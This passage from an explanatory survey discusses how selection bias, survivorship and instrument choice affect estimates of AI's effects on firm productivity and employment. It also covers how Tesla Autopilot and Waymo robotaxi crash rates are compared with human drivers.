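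*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 percent used AI, and larger, younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it. Yet 89 percent of the executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, and over 90 percent said it had not changed employment. If they are right, most of the productivity gap between users and non-users must come from selection. But executives can't observe how their firms would have done without AI, and they could easily miss a small gain among ordinary business fluctuations. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years.

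### Early losses in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys to study AI in manufacturing. This AI came before chatbots and did tasks such as inspecting products by camera and scheduling production. The researchers scored each plant on how widely it used AI. In 2021, about 23 percent of plants used any AI.

Without controls, plants with more AI produced more, but the relationship turned negative once the researchers controlled for size, industry, management practices and equipment. They then tried two other methods. The table gives the change in total factor productivity (output after allowing for the labour, materials and equipment used) for a plant or firm whose AI score was one standard deviation higher.

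| Method | Change in productivity | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing plants, with many controls | −1.33% | Plants in 2021 |
| Instrument | about −44% | Plants whose AI use depended on the instrument, about 3% of the sample |
| Fixed effects, 2012 to 2017 | about −2% | Firms present in both years |

Well-run firms tend to adopt early, which should have made AI look better than it was. The two simpler methods still found losses, which is good reason to believe there were some. The researchers suggest that factories had to rearrange their work around AI. Inventories of half-finished goods rose, and older plants dropped useful management routines, such as reviewing performance figures with workers on the factory floor.

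The 44 percent estimate deserves much less trust. Its instrument comes from a question about what had held back AI use. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise had slightly over 8 percent higher AI use. If that means 0.08 of a standard deviation, the formula divides by 0.08, which multiplies any productivity difference between the two groups that is unrelated to AI by about 12. A difference of about 5 percent would be enough to produce the whole estimate. Only 12 percent of managers named a lack of expertise. The other 88 percent must include many who had never looked into AI and so had no reason to complain about missing expertise, and their plants may be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI.

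McElheran and colleagues tested the exclusion restriction as far as they could. In job shops, which make small custom batches, and in firms with a single plant, the managers' answers didn't predict AI use, so if the restriction holds, they shouldn't predict productivity either. The researchers found only small productivity differences, which chance could explain. The check is sensible, but these plants differ from those behind the 44 percent figure. The researchers treat that figure as describing a small and rather undigitised group.

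### Counting only the survivors

The same study followed firms from 2017 to 2021 and found that heavier AI users grew faster in employment, sales and output per worker. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 percent employment growth over a period when the whole sector shrank by 1.5 percent. McElheran and colleagues see a "J-curve", in which a new technology first lowers a firm's output and later raises it.

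But the growth figures cover only firms that were still in the data in 2021. The researchers say so, and it matters a great deal, because an early loss is just the kind of thing that closes a firm. In this invented example, every firm produces 100 units in 2017:

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in 2017 | 100 | 100 |
| Firms closed by 2021 | 20 | 5 |
| Growth of the surviving firms | +10% | +5% |
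| Change in the whole group's output | −12% | −0.25% |

A study of only the surviving firms would report that adopters grew twice as fast, although adopters as a group lost an eighth of their output. The survivors' growth may not come from the technology, because if the weakest firms close first, those left would have grown faster than average without it.

The bias runs the other way if adopters close less often than other firms. Researchers can check this by reporting how many adopters and non-adopters closed, and by counting closed firms as having zero employees instead of dropping them. The fixed-effects estimate of a 2 percent loss has the same weakness, since it includes only firms that existed in both 2012 and 2017. If AI caused some firms to close between those years, the true loss was larger.

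### Firms that hire AI specialists

More recent data on American listed companies are more favorable to AI. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. Its adopters are therefore firms that build AI or adapt it to their business, and a firm where everyone uses a chatbot but nobody is an AI specialist would score very low. Long (2026), in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, reports the main result. If a firm's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than average, its total factor productivity grew by 7.5 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, or roughly one point a year.

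Babina and colleagues found no such link over the previous decade. That counts against the simplest kind of selection, because if good companies simply tended to hire AI specialists, the link should have appeared then too. But companies that prospered after 2018 may still have spent some of the money on AI specialists. According to Long, earlier productivity trends don't explain the result, but that check can't detect a company whose prospects changed later, for example in 2020. Babina notes that the gains build up over several years, which fits slow learning better than a windfall. Listed companies are also a selected group, because companies that fail or are bought leave the stock exchange.

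An earlier paper by Babina, Fedyk and He found that firms investing more in AI grew faster, mainly by introducing new products. To test whether AI investment caused the growth or the reverse, it used a firm's access to universities that produce many AI graduates as an instrument. But firms close to such universities probably also hire their other graduates and hear about their research sooner, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

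### Danish firms against their own trend

Denmark has a better record of ordinary AI use. Its statistical office kept asking firms about AI in 2022, when the European Union dropped the question, so researchers can tell which firms first reported using it in 2023. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, links these answers to a register of every wage payment in the country.

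Adopters were larger than other firms and had more staff in jobs that AI can help with. So the economists first estimated the path each firm was on in 2021–2022, and then measured how far it strayed:

gap = (adopters' employment − adopters' earlier trend) − (other firms' employment − other firms' earlier trend)

The employment gap reached −6 percent after two years and about −11 percent by late 2025. All of it came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers, whose employment ended up about 15 percent below trend, while employment at large adopters stayed on trend. The firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. In the occupations most exposed to AI, adopters' employment fell about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other jobs.

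The method depends on growth in 2021 and 2022 being a good guide to 2025. A firm might have grown 6 percent a year during the recovery from the pandemic, then slowed to 2 percent with or without AI. After three years at the slower rate, it would have 106 workers for every 100 it started with, 11 percent below the 119 its trend predicts. If adopters had more such booms than other firms in their industry, the method would show job losses from AI where there were none. Adopters and non-adopters kept equally close to their trends before 2023, but this is weak evidence about later years because the economists fitted the trends to those same earlier years, which nearly guaranteed a close fit.

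AI could explain the large fall in exposed jobs, but so could the end of a hiring boom in software and other office work. Comparing firms within narrow industries should remove part of the boom's effect. The economists don't claim that AI caused the fall, because they think firms may have decided on AI and hiring as parts of one strategy. They also warn that non-users are becoming a poor comparison group, since the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025.

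### Why an American study finds growth instead

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports almost the opposite. Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' card payments and bills, can see what its customers pay AI suppliers. Ramp's economists and the data company Revelio Labs matched these payments at 21,559 firms to Revelio's employment estimates, which are based on online professional profiles.

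A firm counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at "high-intensity" adopters, the third that spent the most per employee, was 10.2 percent higher than the comparison group's. The other adopters showed no change.

Adopters had already been growing faster, by 6 percent a year at the median firm against 1.6 percent for firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted but later would, at a similar level of spending, using the Callaway and Sant'Anna method from the study of customer-support agents. Among high-intensity firms, the two groups still differed significantly in 3 of 11 months before adoption. Adopters differed from firms that never adopted in 8 of 11, so the researchers set that comparison aside.

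Matching firms on past growth doesn't account for changes in their plans around the time they adopt AI. About a third of the adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of non-adopters. A start-up that has just raised money will probably buy AI tools and hire staff within the same few months, and comparing earlier headcounts wouldn't reveal this. The measure of intensity adds to the problem because it divides spending in the first three months by headcount before adoption. A firm of 20 that is about to hire 10 more people and buys licences for all 30 would look like an unusually heavy user of AI.

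Survivorship is also a concern. The researchers included a firm only in months when it had at least five workers and spent $5,000 or more through Ramp, so an adopter that shrank to four people left the sample instead of counting as a loss. The same rule applied to comparison firms, but the high-intensity firms were small, with 27 workers on average, and small start-ups often fail.

| | Denmark | Ramp |
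|---|---|---|
| Firms | Firms in an official national survey | Customers of one American payments company |
| Who counts as an adopter | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | Firms that paid at least $100 a month for three months |
| Employment data | Wage payments | Online professional profiles |
| Compared with | The firm's own earlier trend, then non-users | Firms that adopted later |
| Result | 11% below trend by late 2025, all at small firms | +10.2% for the heaviest spenders, none for others |

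Differences between the samples explain part of the contradiction. Nearly two thirds of Ramp's high-intensity adopters were in technology, finance or professional services, and the gain was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software. A software firm that can write code more cheaply may well expand, while a small Danish firm that uses a chatbot for its letters may just not replace an office worker who leaves.

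The sources also define adoption differently. A Danish firm counts as an adopter if it reports any use, even of a free tool, and some firms will misreport, as farmers did with their seed. Ramp's data omit free use but record the month and amount of spending. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that measures of different activities, such as inventing AI or using it, can lead to different conclusions. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found such a difference within a single American survey. Firms that had built AI into business functions such as marketing tended to have falling employment, but workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not linked to falling employment once the researchers controlled for AI use in business functions.

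The two methods could disagree even for the same firms. Suppose adopters grow 9 percent a year before adoption and 6 percent after, while comparison firms grow 3 percent throughout. After two years, the adopters are 6 percent ahead of the comparison firms and 5 percent behind their own earlier trend. The first figure would look like jobs created by AI and the second like jobs lost to it. The example exaggerates the disagreement, because Ramp's later adopters were growing at a rate much closer to that of its early ones. But the Danish method counts a slowdown after adoption as a negative effect, while Ramp's still shows a positive effect as long as adopters grow faster than the comparison group.

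Neither study settles what AI does to employment. The Danish study has better data on employment than the Ramp study but worse data on adoption. Each team could apply the other's method to its own firms, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from method and how much from real differences between Danish shops and American start-ups.

### Using a firm's old mix of jobs

An exposure design tries to avoid the adoption decision altogether. Researchers score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, then average the scores across a firm's payroll in some year before generative AI arrived:

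exposure of a firm = sum over occupations of (share of payroll in the occupation × score of the occupation)

If programmers score 0.8 for AI exposure and warehouse workers 0.1, a firm that spent 60 percent of its 2019 payroll on programmers and the rest on warehouse workers has an exposure of 0.52. A firm that spent 10 percent on programmers has an exposure of 0.17. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have influenced whom the firms employed in 2019. Researchers check whether more exposed firms changed more than others after 2022.

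The difference in productivity growth between highly exposed firms and other firms is an intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect of AI use itself, researchers use exposure as an instrument and divide that difference by the gap in adoption rates. If 45 percent of highly exposed firms use AI and 20 percent of the others do, and productivity rose 2 percentage points more in the exposed firms, the estimated effect is 2 / 0.25, or 8 percentage points.

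The exclusion restriction now requires that a firm's old mix of jobs affected its later productivity only through AI. This is much harder to believe than it would be for a lottery, because a firm's job mix can affect its productivity in many other ways. For example, firms with mostly office workers could switch to remote work during the pandemic. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses firms' pre-Covid job mix to predict how much they adopted remote work, and links remote work to their later use of AI. If remote work accounts for 1 of the 2 points above, the true effect of AI is 4 percent rather than 8.

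An instrument for AI use can also pick up general digitalisation. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) studied how AI changes the tasks of European workers, using an instrument that combined each occupation's exposure to AI with how common AI use was in other occupations or countries. The instrument therefore predicts the most AI use where exposure and adoption elsewhere are both high. It became noticeably weaker in one specification, and the paper concludes that part of its strength came from general digitalisation.

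Other studies use AI adoption among similar firms elsewhere as an instrument. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues matched over 12,000 European firms to comparable American ones and estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs in the short run, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running literature review by aleximas. A European firm can't influence what its American counterparts do, which deals with reverse causation. But a new kind of software or a rise in demand that helps one type of American firm will often help the same type of firm in Europe, so the estimate may still include those effects.

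Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, built an exposure design for Canadian firms and tested it on 20,000 simulated firms whose true gains were known. The method recovered those gains well. The simulation also showed that a common test for earlier trends gives too many false alarms when there are only about 40 industries. A simulation like this can catch errors in the calculation, but it can't show that the exclusion restriction, which Agyekum calls strong, holds for real firms.

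### Who chats with the AI

The occupation scores also have a selection problem. Early scores came from experts or AI models judging which tasks AI could do. Newer ones are based on what people ask chatbots, so they describe only the people who use a particular product. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4 percent of American employment but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment and account for 0.7 percent of the conversations.

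Yin and Ogut estimated how employment changed after 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, using 13.1 million records from a Census Bureau survey. They repeated the analysis with ten sources of conversations from Claude and Microsoft Copilot to measure exposure, changing nothing else. The estimate varied by a factor of 1.9. Exposure scores from the first release of consumer Claude data implied that one standard deviation more exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the latest release. When they replaced consumer conversations with those of Anthropic's business customers, the estimate changed sign.

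Their correction divides each occupation's score by how over-represented it is on the platform:

corrected score = platform score ÷ (share of conversations / share of employment)

For computer and mathematical jobs, the divisor is 32 / 3.4, or about 9. The correction shrank the estimate based on the Anthropic scores by 93 percent, making it indistinguishable from zero. It shrank the estimate for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, by 42 percent. Collecting more conversations wouldn't help, because they would come from the same kinds of people.

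Dividing this way corrects for which occupations appear, but not for which workers or tasks appear within them. The accountants who use Claude may be the ones with the most to gain, and accountants who lost their jobs to AI don't appear in the data. Yin and Ogut treat the corrected and uncorrected estimates as the two ends of a range, assuming that both kinds of selection bias the estimate in the same direction. Some correction is clearly necessary, but dividing by a very small share, such as that of food workers, magnifies any error in that share.

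### A shop assistant for 14 dollars a month

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from October 2023 to July 2025 for sellers on a large Chinese shopping platform, which offered them all the same AI tools. From April 2024 the tools could write listings and make product pictures, and from July they could also help run the shop, for example by suggesting products or answering customers. Each seller had a free month and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month. The platform logged every request, so the researchers knew exactly who used AI and when.

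The researchers studied shops with yearly sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), matching adopters to similar shops that didn't adopt and comparing how the two groups changed over time. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent, mostly because orders rose 47 percent, and the smallest shops gained the most in percentage terms.

With a return this large on $14, one would expect nearly every seller to pay for the tool. A seller who plans to launch ten new products needs pictures and descriptions for them, and so has a reason to use the AI tool that week. Sales then rise because of the new products. Barwick and colleagues report that adopters updated their product lines faster, which could be an effect of AI or the reason for using it. Matching on past sales can't separate the two, because a planned launch doesn't appear in last year's records.

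Randomised trials on an online retail platform, reported in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, found smaller effects. Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan worked on both that paper and the later study that produced the 51.6 percent figure. According to aleximas, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16 percent in the trials, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2 percent. The trials tested single uses of AI, while a seller in the later study could combine many, so the full set could well have had a larger effect. But the gap between the trial results and 51.6 percent is wide enough to suspect that selection explains some of it.

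Barwick and colleagues say instrumental-variable estimates confirm their result. A good instrument is hard to find on such a platform because it must lead some sellers and not others to use the tools, though all have the same access at the same price. Encouragement from the platform's staff, for instance, would probably go to promising shops first. An instrument shouldn't predict sales growth before the tools became available in April 2024. It also shouldn't predict sales among sellers who had no use for the tools, a check that McElheran and colleagues ran on job shops. If an instrument fails either test, its agreement with the 51.6 percent estimate means only that both estimates share a bias.

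### Sales taken from rivals

Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on one shop can be wrong for shops as a whole, because adopters may be taking sales from their neighbours. The saleswoman in the first section similarly closed deals that would have gone to a colleague.

Suppose adopters make a fifth of the sales in a product category. A gap of 51.6 points could mean that their sales rose by 51.6 percent while everyone else's stayed the same, which would raise the category's total by about 10 percent. It could also mean that adopters gained 41.3 percent and the others lost 10.3 percent, which would leave the total unchanged. A seller deciding whether to subscribe can ignore this difference, but a government forecasting growth from studies of firms would greatly overestimate it in the second case.

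Barwick and colleagues therefore looked at whole product categories. Existing shops sold more, and more new shops opened, in the categories where buyers had found it hardest to judge products beforehand and where AI should help most. They conclude that AI expands the market. This is better evidence than a comparison of shops, because sales that move between shops in the same category cancel out. But it is another exposure design, with categories in place of firms, so it assumes that those categories wouldn't have grown faster anyway. Some of the extra sales may also have come from other categories, other websites or physical shops, whose losses the platform's records don't contain.

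Adoption can help other parties as well as hurt them. McElheran and colleagues estimated that plants without AI had 40 percent higher output per worker when other plants in the same firm used it. The size of that estimate is unreliable because it depends on a version of the same doubtful instrument, but knowledge plausibly spreads between a firm's factories.

The Danish economists added up their firm-level employment results by industry. Employment had fallen in the industries most exposed to AI, but adoption accounted for only about a quarter of that pattern. The rest came from firms shrinking throughout those industries, whether or not they used AI. Some of the non-users may have been losing business to rivals that used AI, and the calculation would count those losses as unexplained by adoption.

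## Driver assistance and robotaxis: comparing crash rates fairly

Claims that AI improves safety face the same selection problem as claims that it improves productivity, and cars are the clearest example. In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for how far its cars travel between crashes with and without Autopilot, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road. The figures for the first quarter of 2021 work out to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on, and 48.8 with Autopilot off but safety features such as automatic emergency braking on, so Autopilot seemed to halve the risk.

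Drivers switch Autopilot on and off during a trip, so the unit of adoption is a mile of driving. Comparing each cotton farmer with himself removed differences in skill, but doing the same with drivers wouldn't help, because the same careful driver may use Autopilot on the motorway and switch it off in town, where crashes are more common.

### Motorway miles

Noah Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of the gap in crash rates came from the choice of road. A study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, had found that 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30 percent of other miles. Goodall treated these roads as motorways. A larger study of about 3,500 Americans, filmed in their own cars, had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the motorway as on it.

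These figures are enough to split Tesla's rate by road. If cars on Autopilot have f crashes per 100 million motorway miles and 2.01 × f elsewhere, then:

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9

This gives 22.3 crashes on motorways and 44.9 on other roads. Ordinary American drivers do 28 percent of their miles on motorways, so the rate for Autopilot on that mix of roads would be:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

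The same steps for driving without Autopilot hardly change its rate, because those miles were already close to the ordinary mix.

| | With Autopilot, early 2021 | Without Autopilot, early 2021 | Gap, early 2021 | Average gap, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's figures | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% | 43% |
| Adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% | 10% |

In two of the eleven quarters, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

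The 10 percent gap depends heavily on the estimate that other roads are 2.01 times as dangerous as motorways. If they were 1.5 times as dangerous, the average gap would be about 26 percent, and if they were 2.5 times as dangerous, Autopilot would look about 5 percent worse than ordinary driving. The right ratio also depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, while Goodall used a broader category that includes crashes with about $1,500 of damage. In the study that supplied the 2.01 ratio, airbag crashes were about as common per mile on motorways as elsewhere. Using the airbag-crash ratio would keep the gap near 47 percent, but that ratio is based on only about nine crashes. Road type could therefore explain most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, but these data aren't enough to determine how much of the advantage would remain.

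Goodall also adjusted for age. Americans aged 16 to 24 crash at about twice the average rate. They make up 12 percent of licensed drivers but under 1 percent of the Tesla owners in a survey of 424. If Tesla owners had the same ages as other drivers, Tesla's reported crash rates would be about 11 percent higher. The adjustment raises the rates with and without Autopilot by the same percentage, so it doesn't change the relative gap between them. It does matter when comparing Teslas with the average American car, which is also older and has less safety equipment.

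Some selection remains even on the motorway. Drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or take an exit, which are riskier moments, and some safety features don't work in rain or snow. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes where the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment, but not those where the driver takes over a minute earlier because the road ahead looks difficult.

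### A change in the comparison group

Tesla at first split driving without Autopilot into two groups, with safety features on and off. In January 2023 it merged the two and revised its old figures, explaining that it had found duplicate records and crashes too mild to count. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the versions. For early 2021, the old rates were 48.8 with the features on and 102.2 with them off, and the new combined rate was 101.6.

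An average can be that close to the higher number only if Teslas drove nearly all their miles with the features off. That is hard to believe, since automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. In 8 of the 11 quarters, the combined rate was higher than both of the rates it was supposed to combine. Goodall considers several explanations, including that the new figures omit some driving with the features on, but can't settle on one without more data from Tesla.

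The revision lowered Autopilot's rate for early 2021 only from 23.9 to 21.6, but its apparent advantage over other driving grew from 51 to 79 percent. With Goodall's adjustment for road type, the gap would now be about 66 percent instead of 22. That adjustment can't fix the lack of outside checks on the comparison group, since Tesla publishes neither its crash counts nor its miles. American regulators require carmakers to report severe crashes involving driver-assistance systems, but not the distance driven.

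Tesla could avoid most of these problems by giving a new feature to a random half of its cars first, then comparing the two halves' crash rates over all miles driven. Where drivers switched the feature on wouldn't matter, because both rates would include easy and hard miles. This would measure an intention-to-treat effect, like the effect of Microsoft's invitations to use Copilot.

### How Waymo builds a human benchmark

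Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The company decides where and in what conditions its cars drive, and the software has to handle lane changes and difficult junctions as well as easy stretches of road. Selection bias therefore comes from the choice of place, which researchers can control for much better than a driver's decision to turn on driver assistance.

Waymo's researchers estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places:

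1. They take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Motorways are left out on both sides.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Two cars that collide make one crash but two crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make a robotaxi that drove exactly like a person look nearly 80 percent worse.
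3. They match the kind of crash. Waymo has had to report even slight contacts, while police mostly hear about worse ones. So the main comparisons use crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag, or caused a serious injury or death, whoever was at fault.
4. They correct for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which regulators put at 32 percent of the total. A recorded rate of 2 per million miles becomes 2 / 0.68, or 2.9. They make no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.
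5. They weight each part of the city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

Adjusting the human crash rate for where robotaxis drive can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and drive 20 percent of their miles in the centre. Their citywide average is 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 60 percent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 4.4. If its cars crashed 3.5 times per million miles, they would look worse than human drivers against the citywide average but better against the adjusted rate.

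By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

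Waymo's reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against a benchmark of 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. They had 88 rear-end crashes against 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. A careful robotaxi can avoid running a red light but can do less about being hit from behind. This pattern is good evidence that the driving itself is different, because a benchmark that was too high would make every type of crash look rarer by about the same proportion.

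### An independent count

To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total rather than adding unreported ones to the human total. Their study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read descriptions of the 736 relevant crashes that self-driving car companies had reported for 2021 to 2024, and kept those for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 22 percent of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo's driverless cars.

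Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but this was based on very few crashes.

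The study also provides a check on Waymo's benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas and made no correction for unreported crashes. After dividing their human injury rates by 0.68, as Waymo does, the two sets should differ mainly because of where in each area Waymo drives:

| Area | Human injury crash rate, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
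| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost exactly match the rates for their urban areas. San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times the rate for its urban area, and the city accounts for over half of the injury crashes that the benchmarks predict. Using the urban-area rate for San Francisco would make Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes about 71 percent instead of 82. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because the urban-area rate includes quiet suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark is weighted to reflect the busier streets its cars use. The size of the reduction depends a good deal on that weighting, but it is large either way.

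Comparing insurance claims doesn't require police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims across 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers generally. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

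### Empty cars, dry cities and sober drivers

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo cars carrying fewer people. About half of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty when they crashed. If crashes involving the empty cars had injured people as often as the other crashes did, the reduction would have been roughly 74 percent instead of 81 percent. But crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars can't be the main explanation.

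Neither study could match every road condition. Official mileage figures are yearly averages, so the researchers can't adjust for the time of day. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more at night, when driving is more dangerous, the benchmark is too low, which is unfair to Waymo. Differences in speed favor Waymo, because nearly half of its crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, and slower roads produce milder crashes.

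Waymo's five areas get hardly any snow. This doesn't bias the comparison, because the human drivers in it don't face snow either, but the results are weak evidence about driving in Minneapolis in January. They are also weak evidence about other companies. Most of Waymo's competitors publish no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all of them by comparing their mix of crash types with that of human drivers, but this can't show whether a company crashes often.

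The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is right for a city that wants to know what replacing its current drivers would do. A sober person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi should compare the robotaxi with their own driving, and so expect a smaller benefit. Robotaxis may also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or reverse the gain. But with an injury crash rate 82 percent lower, a fleet would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

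Waymo employees wrote most of this research, including all of the latest benchmarks (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025). This matters less than it does for Tesla's figures, because Waymo publishes its miles by location and a list of the crashes it counted, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. But the independent study also used Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. An outside audit of both would remove the main remaining reason to distrust the comparison.

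### Counting deaths

A fleet needs a very long record to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Suppose people die at a rate of r per mile. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cover M miles without a death with probability e^(−rM), which falls to 5 percent when rM is about 3. At about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance needed for 95 percent confidence is:

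M = 3 / r = 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, it would probably need around 5 billion miles to show that it is safer. These requirements also depend on the human rate, which has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the requirement for a fleet with no deaths would fall from 275 million miles to 224 million.

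Companies had reported no deaths in self-driving car crashes in the period Teoh and colleagues studied. This is weak evidence of safety, because at the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, Waymo would have expected only about one fatal crash in its 50 million miles and had about a one-in-three chance of having none. That rate is higher than 1.09 because it leaves out the safer motorways and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the same rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles.

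Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have less than a 2 percent chance of one or fewer fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so a separate figure for deaths would now be worth publishing.

Researchers use milder outcomes because there are many more of them. Waymo's benchmarks predict that human drivers would have about 1,020 injury crashes over its 271 million miles, and 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Using milder crashes to judge the risk of death assumes that a system which prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones. Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for milder ones, which supports this assumption. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced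 the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

However, those simulations replay human mistakes, and software can make mistakes that people rarely make. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a company General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The arithmetic also assumes a constant risk per mile, but Waymo's miles cover many versions of its software. A fault in a new version could affect the whole fleet, and miles driven with older versions are only partial evidence of how safe the new one is.

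### Opening one city at a time

Waymo's public service started in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Researchers could use a staggered design, like the one used for software firms, to compare the change in crashes after robotaxis arrived in each city with the change over the same period in cities that didn't have them yet. Police would record crashes the same way before and after, so researchers wouldn't need to guess which minor ones to leave out. Each city's total would also include any effects on other drivers and any extra traffic.

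Neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues used this design, and the fleets are still too small for it. Waymo drove about 0.02 percent of the miles in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, so even a 68 percent reduction in crashes on those miles would lower total crashes by about 0.015 percent. That effect would be too small to detect, since the human crash rate in the San Francisco area fell by about 25 percent between 2023 and 2024.

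The design becomes practical once robotaxis do perhaps a tenth of the driving in some districts, where the same reduction would lower total crashes by about 7 percent. Waymo would still choose which districts to open first, and it may prefer those with wide streets or growing demand. It could avoid this bias by picking a group of suitable districts and randomizing the order, as the electronics manufacturer did when it gave its teams Copilot.

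## Chatbots and cyberattacks: measuring harms to a few users and to outsiders

Injuries from robotaxis are fairly easy to count, because police record injury crashes whether or not the car had a driver. Other harms that people fear from AI are harder to count. A chatbot may do most of its damage to a small number of its users, who barely affect the average, and a hacker with an AI tool can harm people who have never used AI.

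### Four weeks of ChatGPT

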